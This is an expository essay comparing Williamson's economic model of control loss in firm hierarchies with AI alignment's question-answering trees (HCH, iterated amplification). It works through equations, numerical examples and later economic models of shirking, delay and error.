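# Control Loss in Hierarchies and the Depth of Question-Answering Trees

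## Question-answering trees and the comparison with firms

In the economics of organisations, control loss is the gap between what the person at the top of a hierarchy intends and what the people at the bottom do. Economists have used the term since the 1960s to explain why firms do not grow without limit. Each layer of management passes on only part of what the layer above wanted, so the gap widens with every layer. A question-answering tree has the same shape as a firm. Someone receives a question, splits it into subquestions and hands those to others, who may split them again. The answers travel back up until the first person can reply. AI safety researchers became interested in such trees as a way to supervise AI systems on problems too large for one person to judge, and some of the trees they have in mind are far larger than any company.

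### HCH

The best-known tree of this kind is HCH, which Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later led alignment work at OpenAI, defined in *Humans Consulting HCH*, first posted in January 2016. In the definition, a person named Hugh has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. So the Hugh it imitates can also consult a machine, which imitates another Hugh, and so on. The name is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano thought HCH was the best way then available to define "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, but added that it had plenty of problems.

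The definition leaves several things open. Rafael Harth, commenting under Christiano's post, pointed out that HCH is a family of schemes, one for each choice of person and of the time each copy has to think. (A copy's clock stops while the copies below it work.) The definition also does not fix where the asking ends. Another commenter, Vaniver, observed that if Hugh forwards every question unchanged, the result is an infinite tower in which nobody does any work. Hugh needs a habit such as answering the questions he can and splitting the rest. Christiano also conceded that if the chain of questions never reaches a bottom, more than one pattern of answers fits the definition, and some may be bad. A tree with a fixed number of levels avoids this problem because the people on the lowest level have nobody to ask and must answer alone.

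### One question, two levels down

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sketches how one might break up a realistic question. A city wants to know which of two designs for a public transit system is better. The person at the top asks how the designs compare in usefulness, how they compare in total cost, and what risks each carries. The copy who receives the cost question splits it into questions about construction costs, maintenance costs, non-financial costs such as disruption during construction, and how to weigh money spent now against money spent later.

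Suppose the four copies at this second level answer without asking anyone else. One reports that design A costs a fifth more to build. Another finds A cheaper to maintain, a third warns that building it would close a shopping street for two years, and the last recommends an interest rate for comparing present and future spending. The copy asked about cost combines these answers and reports only that A is somewhat more expensive overall. The person at the top considers that report with the answers on usefulness and risk, then chooses a design.

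Information can be lost in both directions. The person at the top may have cared most about small shopkeepers, but the words "compare the total cost" do not convey that, so a copy lower down decides how much the closed street should count. On the way back up, four findings become one sentence that omits the street. Values can be lost as well as facts, since Christiano and colleagues note that combining the subanswers requires value judgments about which risks to accept and how to compare one benefit with another.

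The person who receives the original question is the root of the tree. Everyone in the tree, including the root, is a node, and a node that answers without asking anyone is a leaf. A handoff is one node passing a question to another. A tree of n levels has d = n − 1 handoffs between root and leaf, so d = 2 in the transit example. The span, s, is the number of subquestions one node asks. In the transit example, the root asks three and the cost node asks four.

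*The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) restates Oliver Williamson's 1967 model of firm size. Its central quantity, here called fidelity (α), is the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. If fidelity is the same at every layer, a fraction α^d of the top's intentions survives d handoffs, and the control loss is 1 − α^d. In a question-answering tree, fidelity would be the fraction of a parent node's purpose that the child's work serves. Nobody could read that number off the transit example, and using a single figure is a simplification for firms too.

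In the plain version of HCH, messages travel only up and down. Vaniver illustrated this with a mathematical conjecture that Hugh cannot prove but could if he had lemmas A, B and C, so he asks for each. The copy of Hugh working on A finds that it would follow from three smaller lemmas and asks for those. Each copy may return a proof, a disproof, or an admission that it could not make progress. Since messages do not pass between branches, copies in different parts of the tree may prove the same lemma thousands of times.

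### Training a model to imitate the tree

Nobody can run HCH as defined, but AI researchers care about it because a training method called iterated amplification aims to produce a model that behaves like such a tree. The method is for tasks where a person can neither demonstrate a good answer nor reliably recognise one. In the version that Christiano and colleagues describe, a person answers a question by putting subquestions to copies of the current model and combining their answers. The model trains on the results, the person uses the improved model for the next round, and the cycle repeats. At first the model's answers are random, so it can learn only the simple answers that the person gives unaided. The person can then use those to build slightly harder answers, which the model learns in turn. If all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the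 person, although the training never runs more than one level of the tree at a time. The model can reach an answer in its own way, but its training target is whatever the person and the copies produce together. If answers get worse as the tree deepens, the target gets worse too, and nothing in the training pushes the model to do better than the target.

The evidence that this works on hard questions is thin. The 2018 experiments used five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a graph, with a hand-written program in place of the person. Christiano and colleagues said that these experiments gave no evidence on whether people can break up interesting real tasks. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) still listed iterated amplification among techniques proposed but not yet evaluated on realistic tasks, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) calls it an open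 question which tasks can be usefully broken up. Patel (2026), introducing an interview titled *Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano's view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

Trees of model copies now exist. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, trained a single language model to delegate subtasks to fresh copies of itself, which can delegate in turn. The model decides when to delegate, what to ask for and how to combine the results. On the harder tasks, its trees went up to ten levels deep. The aim was better performance on long tasks rather than supervision, but the structure is the same as that of a question-answering tree, with one policy at every node, questions going down and results coming back.

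### Ten levels, ten subquestions, one day each

Under Christiano's post, a commenter called cousin_it complained that infinite trees are hard to reason about and asked what the hardest problem was that a limited, ten-level tree could solve, if each person could think for one day and put ten questions to the next level. Christiano replied that it depends on the human, but that this was in the ballpark of "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least with pointers allowed. Christiano added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. A pointer is a reference that lets someone pass on or consult a longer piece of work without reading it through.

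The size of this tree is simple to work out. There is one person at the root, ten on the next level, a hundred on the next, and so on through nine handoffs to 10⁹ leaves. The total is

1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ = (10¹⁰ − 1) / 9 = 1,111,111,111 people.

Nine in ten people in the tree are leaves. If each person works for a day, together they do about three million years of thinking. If everyone asks all ten subquestions at once, the work finishes within ten days, because no chain from root to leaf contains more than ten people. It takes longer if later questions depend on earlier answers.

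Cousin_it was not persuaded, replying that one day is not enough to get fluent even with calculus, and asked what a typical day would look like for the people at each level. Christiano left that fair question unanswered in the thread. The tree does three million years of thinking in total, but no one in it studies anything for longer than a day. A person at a leaf who needs calculus must either learn it that day or receive the relevant piece in the question. Any understanding that takes more than one person's day to build has to be carried in the messages, which is presumably why Christiano wanted pointers. The guess about general relativity is a remark in a comment thread with no calculation behind it, so it should not carry much weight as a forecast. It is useful mainly because it gives a specific goal for a tree of a specific size.

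### A firm beside the tree

People who write about amplification readily compare it with a firm. Ajeya Cotra's outline of the method, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, explains the amplification step using the example of a chief executive who gets orders of magnitude more done in a day by delegating to a large team. The correspondence is fairly close when set out item by item.

| In a firm | In a question-answering tree |
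|---|---|
| Top manager | Root |
| Manager | Parent node |
| Production worker | Leaf |
| Instruction | Subquestion, with any background the parent attaches |
| Report | Answer |
| Number of subordinates per manager | Number of subquestions per node |
| Wage, rising with each level | Computing cost, the same for a given amount of thinking at any level |
| Goods made at the bottom | Answer given at the top |

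The last row matters more than it may seem to. In Williamson's model, as van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn describe it, the shop floor produces the firm's output, and reports travel upward so that managers can give sensible instructions. In a tree, the output is the root's answer, so the leaves' work is no use to the person who asked until it has reached the root through nodes that each summarise and combine it.

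The members of an HCH tree also differ greatly from a firm's staff because they are all the same person. They share a vocabulary, a set of values and a way of approaching problems, and none of them wants another's job. Christiano and colleagues made a similar point about copies of a trained model. In their scheme, the copies are trained only to solve the problem in front of them, so whoever coordinates them doesn't have to manage incentives, politics or conflicting preferences, which are the subject of much of the economics of the firm.

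The other difference is that labour in the tree may be nearly free. A firm stops adding layers when a further layer costs more in wages than it brings in. Canbäck noted in his 2002 doctoral thesis, *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, that no business in the United States then had more than a million employees or more than ten hierarchical levels. The tree in Christiano's guess also has ten levels, but it has about 1.1 billion people. (A firm with a million employees and ten levels would have an average span of roughly four and a half, against the tree's ten.) Running a billion copies of a model would still be expensive, but iterated amplification does not require it. In the 2018 experiments, producing one training answer took between three and ten calls to the model, regardless of the depth of the tree it was learning to imitate.

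Neither plentiful labour nor a recipient who is a copy of the sender guarantees that a message arrives intact. The comparison with firms therefore leaves three questions. The first is how the quality of the root's answer changes as the number of handoffs grows. The second is whether copies of one person escape the loss that economists describe, or whether enough of it comes from passing messages on that it would persist between a person and an exact duplicate. The third is whether a tree with labour to spare can repair any loss that persists, by putting the same question to several copies or by having some of them check the others' work.

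## Williamson's model of control loss

In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), Williamson set out to explain why firms stop growing. According to Goubko and Mishin's *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms*, Martin Beckmann had modelled the cost of managers' pay in 1960 and found that it rises roughly in line with the size of the firm. If every manager has ten subordinates, a firm with a thousand production workers needs 111 managers and a firm with a million needs 111,111. Both have about one manager for every nine workers, so a firm that can afford its managers at one size can afford them at any size. Since managers' pay alone could not explain the limit, Williamson looked to the way people pass on messages, a problem that gets worse with each layer of the hierarchy.

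### The owl that became a cat

The idea had three sources, which van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn quote at length. The first was a remark by the economist Kenneth Boulding in a lecture to the American Economic Association. He said that almost all organisations tend to give the person in charge a false picture, and that in large and authoritarian ones the people at the top are likely to be "operating in purely imaginary worlds". He thought this might be the most basic reason why returns to size eventually diminish.

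Anthony Downs, an economist who studied bureaucracies, had stated a similar Law of Diminishing Control, which holds that the people at the top of an organisation have less control over what it does as it grows. Uemura's *A Considerations on the Organizational Hierarchy and Motivational Structure in the Firm* lists this law with two others from Downs: nobody can fully control a large organisation, and an organisation's actions become harder to coordinate as it grows.

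Boulding and Downs described a tendency, and Williamson turned to the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett for a mechanism. In the 1920s and 1930s, Bartlett had studied what he called serial reproduction, in which one person hears a passage and repeats it to a second, who repeats it to a third, and so on. He found startling changes even in short chains. Names and numbers seldom lasted beyond a few retellings, events changed order, and some opinions turned into their opposites. The people in the chain were often content with their versions and believed they had dropped only unimportant details. Bartlett also had eighteen people redraw a picture of an owl, each working from the previous person's sketch, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat.

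Later experiments support Bartlett's main point. In a 2014 review cited by Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, Roediger and colleagues concluded that virtually every experiment with Bartlett's technique finds more error in longer chains. These experiments are weaker evidence about firms. Someone retelling a story in a laboratory cannot ask the previous person what they meant, and loses nothing if the story comes out wrong. A manager can ask, put instructions in writing and check the results, although Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that people misread formal documents too. The owl in Bartlett's experiment also did not lose a constant tenth of its likeness with each drawing. Williamson's assumption that every layer passes on the same fraction is a simplification that Bartlett's experiments do not establish.

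### Two losses in one number

Williamson's model combines the loss from passing information through more levels with the loss from the head's limited time. Suppose the head of a chain of shops deals directly with ten shop managers. The chain grows to a hundred shops, and the head appoints ten regional directors with ten shops each. News from a shop now passes through a director, which gives it one more chance to change. The head also has no more working hours than before, so if the head was already fully occupied, learning anything about the ninety new shops means learning less about the original ten. Williamson described this as trading depth for breadth.

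The same happens on the way down. The head's instructions now cover ten times as many shops, so they contain less detail about each, and a director interprets them before a shop manager sees them. They are also based on the poorer information that reached the head. Williamson called the combined effect control loss and noted that it would occur even if everyone in the firm had the same objectives.

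A single number, the fidelity α, covers both the loss in reports going up and the loss in orders coming down. It measures what finally gets done, so it already includes the damage to the reports on which the orders were based. A hierarchy with d handoffs therefore keeps a fraction α^d, not α^(2d), even though messages cross each layer in both directions.

Williamson returned to the subject in his 1970 book, *Corporate Control and Business Behavior*. According to Hiraike (平池, 1977), in *組織目的と組織統制* ("Organisational goals and organisational control"), the book argues that firms need layers because a person can absorb, store and process only so much information. This keeps each manager's span small, so a large firm must have many levels. The book also distinguishes simple control loss, which comes from condensing information and from imperfect coordination, from compound control loss, in which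 people distort messages on purpose. The 1967 equations require only simple control loss.

### The equations

The model treats the number of levels as the firm's one decision and takes everything else as given.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | Number of levels, counting the top manager and the production workers |
| s | Span: subordinates per manager, the same at every level |
| α | Fidelity, between 0 and 1, the same at every layer |
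| N_i | Number of people on level i, counting from the top |
| θ | Output of a worker whose effort wholly serves the top's intentions |
| Q | Total useful output |
| w0 | Wage of a production worker |
| β | Ratio of a manager's wage to a direct subordinate's, greater than 1 |
| P | Price of a unit of output |
| r | Cost per unit of output other than wages |

There is one person at the top, s on the next level and s² on the one below, so N_i = s^(i−1) and the bottom level has s^(n−1) production workers. Only they produce anything. Their instructions have passed through n − 1 handoffs, so a fraction α^(n−1) of their effort serves what the top wanted. Useful output is therefore

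Q = θ · s^(n−1) · α^(n−1) = θ(αs)^(n−1).

For the wage bill, start at the bottom, where each of the s^(n−1) workers earns w0. One level up there are s times fewer people, each earning β times as much, and the same ratios apply at every further level. The sum is

w0 · (s^n − β^n) / (s − β),

which is very close to w0 · s^n / (s − β), because β is much smaller than s. With a span of ten, five levels and β = 1.5, the simplification ignores about 8 in 100,000.

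Set θ to 1, so that one fully effective worker makes one unit. Profit is then what the firm earns on its output after non-wage costs, minus wages:

profit = (P − r)(αs)^(n−1) − w0 · s^n / (s − β).

To find the best number of levels, treat n as if it could take any value and set the derivative of profit to zero:

(P − r)(αs)^(n−1) · ln(αs) = w0 · s^n / (s − β) · ln s.

The left side is the gain from a little more depth and the right side is its cost in wages. Dividing both sides by (P − r) · s^(n−1) · ln(αs) leaves

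α^(n−1) = [w0 / (P − r)] · [s / (s − β)] · [ln s / ln(αs)].

Taking logarithms and solving for n gives the best number of levels, n*:

n* = 1 + (1 / ln α) · [ln(w0 / (P − r)) + ln(s / (s − β)) + ln(ln s / ln(αs))].

At this point the second derivative equals the wage bill times ln s times ln α. This is negative because α is less than 1, so the formula gives a maximum. The formula requires αs to be greater than 1, since otherwise ln(αs) is zero or negative and the last term is undefined.

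### A firm with nine levels

Suppose each manager has ten subordinates (s = 10) and earns 1.5 times as much as each of them (β = 1.5), and a worker's wage is a third of what the firm would earn from that worker's output if nothing were lost (w0 / (P − r) = 1/3). These round numbers are only illustrative. At α = 0.9, the three logarithms in the bracket are −1.099, 0.163 and 0.047, which sum to −0.889. Dividing by ln 0.9 = −0.105 gives 8.44, and adding 1 gives an n* of about 9.4 levels. At α = 0.8, the same steps give about 4.7.

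A firm cannot have 9.4 levels, so the table shows profit for whole numbers of levels. It uses α = 0.9 and measures money in units of a production worker's wage. Revenue is net of non-wage costs.

| Levels | Fidelity from top to bottom | Production workers | Useful output | Revenue | Wages | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.81 | 100 | 81 | 243 | 117 | 126 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 10,000 | 6,561 | 19,683 | 11,764 | 7,919 |
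| 7 | 0.53 | 1 million | 0.53 million | 1.59 million | 1.18 million | 0.42 million |
| 8 | 0.48 | 10 million | 4.8 million | 14.3 million | 11.8 million | 2.6 million |
| 9 | 0.43 | 100 million | 43 million | 129 million | 118 million | 11.5 million |
| 10 | 0.39 | 1 billion | 387 million | 1,162 million | 1,176 million | −14.2 million |

With a span of ten, profit is highest at nine levels, and adding a tenth turns it into a loss. A ten-level firm would have as many people as the tree in Christiano's guess about general relativity. One more level makes such a difference because it multiplies the size of the firm by ten, and a small loss per worker becomes a very large one across a billion workers.

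Small changes in fidelity have very large effects on size. At α = 0.8, the best whole number of levels is five, which gives 11,111 people instead of 111 million. At α = 0.87, it is seven, which gives about 1.1 million people, roughly the size of the largest real companies. That match should not count as evidence for the model, because other combinations of span and wages would produce it too.

Uemura finds that the best number of levels, n*, rises with fidelity and span, and falls as wages rise relative to the price of output or as the pay step between levels grows. In the example with α = 0.9, n* is 9.4. It falls to 5.6 if w0 / (P − r) rises from a third to a half, but only to 8.9 if β rises from 1.5 to 2. Cutting the span from ten to five lowers n* to 7.4, but the best whole number of levels is then seven and the firm shrinks to fewer than 20,000 people.

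### Why wages set the limit

In the table, useful output grows with every added level, including the tenth, which raises it from 43 million to 387 million. The firm therefore doesn't stop at nine levels because a deeper firm would get less done. An extra level multiplies the number of workers by s and the useful share of each worker's effort by the fidelity α, so it multiplies total useful output by αs, which is nine here. Output would shrink with depth only if αs were less than 1. That would require fidelity below 0.1 with ten subordinates per manager, or below 0.5 with two.

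The same point can be put in terms of the workforce. If L is the number of production workers, the model implies

Q = L^(1 + ln α / ln s).

For a span of ten, the exponent is about 0.95 at α = 0.9 and 0.90 at α = 0.8. Ten times as many workers therefore do nine or eight times as much useful work, respectively, so control loss causes only mildly diminishing returns in total output.

Having to pay every worker in full limits the firm's size. Including a share of the managers' pay, each production worker costs w0 · s / (s − β), which is about 1.18 wages in the example however deep the firm is. The revenue from each worker is 3 · α^(n−1) wages, which falls with every level. Revenue equals cost when α^(n−1) reaches 0.39, which happens just short of ten levels at α = 0.9 and just past five at α = 0.8.

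Firm size is limited only if there is control loss and labour costs money. If α were 1, each worker would bring in three times the wage and cost 1.18 times the wage at any depth, so the firm would grow without limit. Uemura notes that only a fall in the product's price or a rise in the price of labour could then stop it. If labour were free, the firm would also grow without limit, as long as αs stayed above 1.

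At the calculated profit-maximizing number of layers, α^(n−1) is 0.41 when α = 0.9 and 0.43 when α = 0.8, so in both cases well over half of the workers' effort does not serve what the top intended. Wages and prices largely determine how much loss the owner should accept, and α determines how many layers produce that loss. An owner who wants the greatest profit should accept it, but someone who cares about how closely each piece of work follows the original purpose would stop adding layers much sooner, because that closeness falls with every handoff.

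### What the model assumes

The basic version applies the same α at every layer. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn give a more general form in which each layer has its own fidelity and the surviving fraction is the product of them all. One bad handoff can therefore lose more than several good ones combined. Four handoffs at 0.95 followed by one at 0.5 leave about 0.41 of the original intention, roughly what eight or nine handoffs at 0.9 would leave.

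Williamson also assumed that loss accumulates, with nothing systematically offsetting it. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn defend this with an example. If 90% of the top's instructions reach the next manager intact, and 95% of those reach the worker, then 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% arrive. They think it would be odd to expect the garbled 10% to be corrected on its way down. The assumption is reasonable when people simply pass a message along, although Marris and Mueller disputed it in 1980, but it is less reasonable when people look for mistakes. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn accept that a manager with several sources of information can cross-check them, and mention that Unilever's Dutch branch cultivated its works councils partly for this reason. In their account, such checks raise α towards 1 but never to 1, so the form of the model doesn't change.

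The worked example also holds fidelity fixed while the span changes, although in practice a manager with five subordinates can spend more time with each than a manager with ten. Williamson developed a version in which α depends on the span. To manage a hundred workers, a firm with a span of ten needs three levels and a firm with a span of five needs four. If fidelity at the wider span is 0.8, two handoffs leave 0.64. The firm with the narrower span has three handoffs. It can still lose less control, but only if closer supervision raises fidelity above about 0.86.

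The model adds up the workers' outputs, so if half of a worker's effort is wasted, the firm loses half of that worker's output and nobody else's. Goubko and Mishin object that people form firms largely because their work fits together. Their own model takes the other extreme, where the least productive worker determines the output of the whole firm. Under that kind of rule, it would no longer be true that total useful output keeps growing whenever αs is above 1.

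Finally, the model uses one number for control over everything a firm does. In the 1980s a co-author of the 2015 article came across a United Nations soil survey in Sierra Leone. The UN had sent foreign experts, and the local government was to provide transport, which never came. Work stopped after a few months, but the experts were still there two or three years later. The co-author had worked for the UN agency involved and had often seen how strictly it managed money, so spending had probably followed the plan exactly. But someone in the hierarchy had failed to report that the survey was producing nothing. Fidelity was close to 1 for the budget and close to 0 for the survey, and an average would describe neither.

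### When control collapses over time

Williamson assumed that α stays constant over time and asked only how many levels a firm should have. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) asked what happens to α when a superior and a subordinate keep exchanging messages. They simulated one link in the chain of command under favorable conditions, with an extremely intelligent superior, an honest and obedient subordinate, and an unchanging outside world.

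Each cycle of the simulation works as follows.

1. The superior gives orders and asks for information. Both are only as good as what the superior currently knows, which starts out perfect.
2. Random garbling slightly damages the messages. The subordinate does what the orders seem to require and answers the question as understood.
3. The subordinate adds a small amount of unrequested information that seems relevant.
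4. The answer reaches the superior, again with some garbling, and becomes the basis for the next orders and the next request.

A superior with slightly wrong information therefore asks slightly wrong questions, and the answers may leave that superior worse informed. In the first version, the quality of the answer was proportional to the quality of the request, and control varied but never collapsed. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn considered this unrealistic, so they raised the quality of the request to the power 1.2 and changed nothing else. They ran the simulation ten times for 100 decision periods each. In eight runs, control collapsed suddenly and permanently, at unpredictable times. In the other two, it stayed high throughout but collapsed when they extended the runs.

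The exponent of 1.2 matters because it creates a tipping point. In the printed program, garbling never damages a message by more than 2%, and the unrequested information adds 0.003 in each cycle. Suppose the superior's information is 1% short of perfect. Raising 0.99 to the power 1.2 increases the shortfall to about 1.2%, and the extra information then reduces it to 0.9%, so the superior slowly recovers. A shortfall of 2% grows to 2.4% and falls back only to 2.1%. The tipping point is at about 1.5%. Smaller shortfalls shrink, while larger ones grow by up to a fifth in each cycle until almost no information is left. Since garbling can reach 2%, a run of heavy garbling will eventually push the link past that point. With an exponent of 1 there is no tipping point, because a shortfall of any size shrinks by 0.003 in each cycle unless new garbling adds to it.

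The collapse therefore depends entirely on the exponent, and the case for the exponent is weak. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn cite experiments, including Bartlett's, in which people distorted material more when it made less sense to them. Those experiments support an exponent above 1, but they do not yield the figure 1.2 or show that it applies to managers asking for reports. The reason for adopting it was also partly that the first version failed to produce the collapse they expected. They say themselves that the model proves nothing and offer it as a plausible reason to think that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, meaning that the superior knows too little even to find out what has gone wrong. (Their printed program has small problems as well. It gives the exponent as "1-2", presumably a misprint, and averages each line over a hundred trials, which would blur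 any sudden collapse.)

The simulation also describes a different process from the one in Williamson's equations. Williamson's loss grows with the number of layers a message crosses, and it occurs from the first message. The 2015 collapse happens within a single layer and takes many rounds, each starting from the errors of the last. A hierarchy that works on one task and then dissolves would still suffer Williamson's loss, but it might well finish before the collapse had time to develop.

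## Later models and the different causes of loss at each layer

Williamson derived the best number of levels from the fidelity α, but took α as given. Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, reads much of the later economics of hierarchies as an attempt to explain α, and concludes that the attempt has not fully succeeded. Some economists looked for the cause of the loss at each layer in self-interest. Others assumed that everyone in the firm wants the same thing, and studied the time and energy it takes to read, think and talk. Garicano and Prat (2011), in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, describe these as two parallel lines of research and consider the work on self-interest more developed.

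A question-answering tree made up of copies of one person should largely avoid losses that arise only from conflicting interests, but losses that also arise among people who fully agree could persist.

### Shirking

Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, asked whether laziness could explain why firms stop growing. In their model, as Mookherjee sets it out, everyone below the owner likes money and dislikes effort, and each employee chooses what fraction a of the week to work. Supervisors divide their time equally among their subordinates. The more time a supervisor has for each one, the higher the probability p that the employer learns how much that person worked. An employee whom the supervisor has checked earns only the fraction a of the full-time wage w, while an unchecked employee earns all of it. The employee therefore picks the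 a that maximises

p · u(wa) + (1 − p) · u(w) − v(a),

where u is the value the employee puts on money and v is the unpleasantness of the work. Frequent checks make people work more.

An owner who supervises everyone personally cannot expand forever, because each extra worker leaves less attention for the rest. The owner can hire supervisors, but they shirk too, and so would anyone hired to watch them. Calvo and Wellisz showed that the loss still need not compound from layer to layer, as Williamson supposed it would.

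Suppose an owner supervises ten workers, who each work 0.8 of the week. A full week's production is worth 1 and the average wage is 0.5, so profit is 10 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 3. To expand, the owner hires ten supervisors and watches them instead. They face the same chance of a check as the workers did, so they also work 0.8 of the week. The owner gave each worker a tenth of a week's attention. A supervisor who works 0.8 of a week can give eight workers the same attention, so the firm now has 80 workers, who still work 0.8 of the week. The owner can repeat the step as often as seems profitable.

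| Levels below the owner | Supervisors | Production workers | Output | Wages | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 80 | 64 | 45 | 19 |
| 3 | 90 | 640 | 512 | 365 | 147 |

In general, a new bottom level of M workers adds (M / m)(π − P) to profit, where m is the number of workers the owner would supervise alone, π is the profit from doing so, and P is the value of a full week's production. Adding a level therefore raises profit whenever the owner makes more by supervising than by doing production work. In the example, the second level adds (80 / 10)(3 − 1) = 16.

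Each worker wastes a fifth of the week whether the firm has one level or ten. Supervisors are idle too, but the firm compensates by giving each one fewer people to watch, so their idleness doesn't make the workers waste more time. The extra wages come to roughly the same amount per worker at any depth. Shirking on its own therefore produces a constant loss rather than one that grows as α^d.

The result depends on employees not knowing when they will be checked. Calvo and Wellisz also considered employees who know exactly when a supervisor will be watching and work only then. In that case, an hour of production takes an hour of supervision, which takes an hour of supervision from the level above. The owner's working week therefore caps total production, however many levels the firm has. If some checks can be unannounced, one supervisor can keep several people at work and the cap disappears.

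Camacho and White (1981) discussed the paper in the same journal, in *A Note on Loss of Control and the Optimum Size of the Firm*. The main result reappears in later variants that Mookherjee reviews. Datta let owners judge supervisors by their workers' output, and Tsumagari gave supervisors overlapping areas so that their reports could be cross-checked. Neither found a limit to the size of the firm under reasonable conditions. In Tsumagari's version, the firm can even grow without adding levels.

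All these results assume honest supervisors. Jean Tirole pointed out in 1986 that a worker can bribe a supervisor to hide evidence. The owner can prevent this by rewarding the supervisor for disclosing the evidence, or by giving the worker less to gain from hiding it, but both reduce profit. Datta sketched a case in which collusion does limit the firm's size. The owner catches colluding supervisors when audits at successive levels are inconsistent, which becomes less likely as the firm grows. McAfee and McMillan derived a limit from private information instead in *Organizational diseconomies of scale* (1990). Employees who know something their superiors don't can use it to get paid more than the job requires. The firm can recover some of that money only by distorting their incentives, and the resulting inefficiency varies with the length of the hierarchy.

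### When managers' effort multiplies

Qian (1994), in *Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy*, put Williamson's multiplication back into a model of shirking. The firm chooses the effort and wage at every level, the spans and the number of levels together. The output of each production worker depends on that worker's effort and on the effort of every manager above. If the levels work fractions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ of full time and there are M production workers, revenue is

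P · M · a₁ · a₂ · … · aₙ.

Effort now takes the place of fidelity. An employee caught doing less than the agreed amount earns nothing. A supervisor with a span of s checks each employee with probability 1/s, so an employee who does no work still collects the wage w with probability 1 − 1/s. Working is worthwhile only if w − v(a) is at least (1 − 1/s)w. The firm therefore has to pay at least s · v(a), so the minimum wage for a given level of effort rises in proportion to the span.

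Qian found that wages and effort fall from the top of the hierarchy to the bottom. This makes sense because a lapse at the top scales down the whole firm's output, and the firm has to pay only one top manager for extra effort. As a firm grows without better technology, its workers do less and earn less, while top managers work harder and earn more.

Published accounts disagree on whether this limits the size of the firm. Mookherjee distinguishes two cases. If people can only work fully or not at all, the firm makes everyone work fully and its growth has no limit. If working close to full time becomes unbearably unpleasant, everyone's effort stays below 1, the product shrinks towards zero as levels are added, and growth stops. Goubko and Mishin report that profit in Qian's model always rises with size, so loss of control does not limit the firm's size.

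The disagreement seems to turn on how hard the people at the top work. If every level falls 10% short, ten levels leave 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35 of the possible output, and the figure goes on falling towards zero. But suppose the shortfall is 10% at the bottom and halves with each level up. The product is then

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × …

and never drops below 0.81, however many levels there are. Qian's finding that top managers work harder as the firm expands suggests something more like this second pattern, which favours Goubko and Mishin's reading. It also shows how much Williamson's result owes to the assumption that α is the same at every layer.

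Mookherjee's more basic objection is that Qian doesn't explain what a supervisor does to affect output directly. In the shirking model, a supervisor matters only by making subordinates work, but Qian's revenue formula gives the supervisor's effort a second, direct effect on output. The multiplication that produces the loss is still an assumption, as it was in 1967.

### Delay

Keren and Levhari (1979), in *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy*, model loss from delay and leave out garbled messages and shirking. Their hierarchy oversees a fixed number of production units, and its costs are managers' wages plus the harm done by slow decisions. A manager with s subordinates takes a · s + b units of time to process information, where a is the time per subordinate and b is a fixed delay. Information passes through each level in turn, so the delays add up.

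The table applies this rule to 64 shops, with a and b both equal to 1. The spans run from the top manager downwards.

| Spans | Managers | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 65 |
| 4, then 16 | 5 | 22 |
| 8, then 8 | 9 | 18 |
| 4, then 4, then 4 | 21 | 15 |
| 2 at each of six levels | 63 | 18 |

Adding levels to this organisation saves a great deal of time at first, because more managers share the reading. But each level also adds a fixed delay, which eventually exceeds the time saved by splitting the reading further.

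The table also illustrates Keren and Levhari's main result, which is that spans should widen towards the bottom. Spans of 4 and then 16 require four fewer managers than spans of 8 and then 8, but add four units of delay, so they are better whenever a unit of delay costs less than one manager's wage. When only speed matters, the best spans are equal. Keren and Levhari saw some support for this in how spans tend to widen downwards in businesses but are more uniform in armies, where wages matter less.

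Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, started from the calculation itself. Managers in this model are processors of limited speed who carry out a task that they can divide up freely, such as adding numbers or finding the largest. An efficient organisation is one that cannot get faster without hiring more managers. Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, give the shortest time for N items and P managers as

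N / P + log₂ P,

when both N / P and log₂ P are whole numbers. One manager needs 64 units of time for 64 items, eight managers need 11, and 32 managers need 7. Going from 32 to 64 managers saves nothing. The fastest hierarchy looks odd beside an ordinary organisation chart. Senior managers process raw data like everyone else, because otherwise they would sit idle until the first reports came in, and some people report directly to a superior several levels up.

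Bolton and Dewatripont (1994) derived a more familiar pyramid in *The Firm as a Communication Network*. In their model, information keeps arriving, and people need time to absorb what others send them. They read faster if they specialise in one kind of information, so working together is worthwhile when specialising saves more time than communicating takes. Managers in an efficient network delegate only when they have too much to do.

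The right answer still reaches the top, only later, so none of this is a loss of control in Williamson's sense. Delay harms the answer only if the facts change in the meantime, which cannot happen with a question such as whether a theorem is true. *Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation* studies the case where the facts do change. Delays accumulate as the hierarchy grows, until the work of the office at the top is worth less than the office costs to run, which limits the organisation's size. The best hierarchy is smaller when conditions change faster.

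### Honest mistakes

Schulte and Grüner added errors to Radner's model. Their managers, who are equally able and have the same preferences, must pick the best of N options by comparing two at a time. In each comparison, a manager mistakenly discards the better option with probability q.

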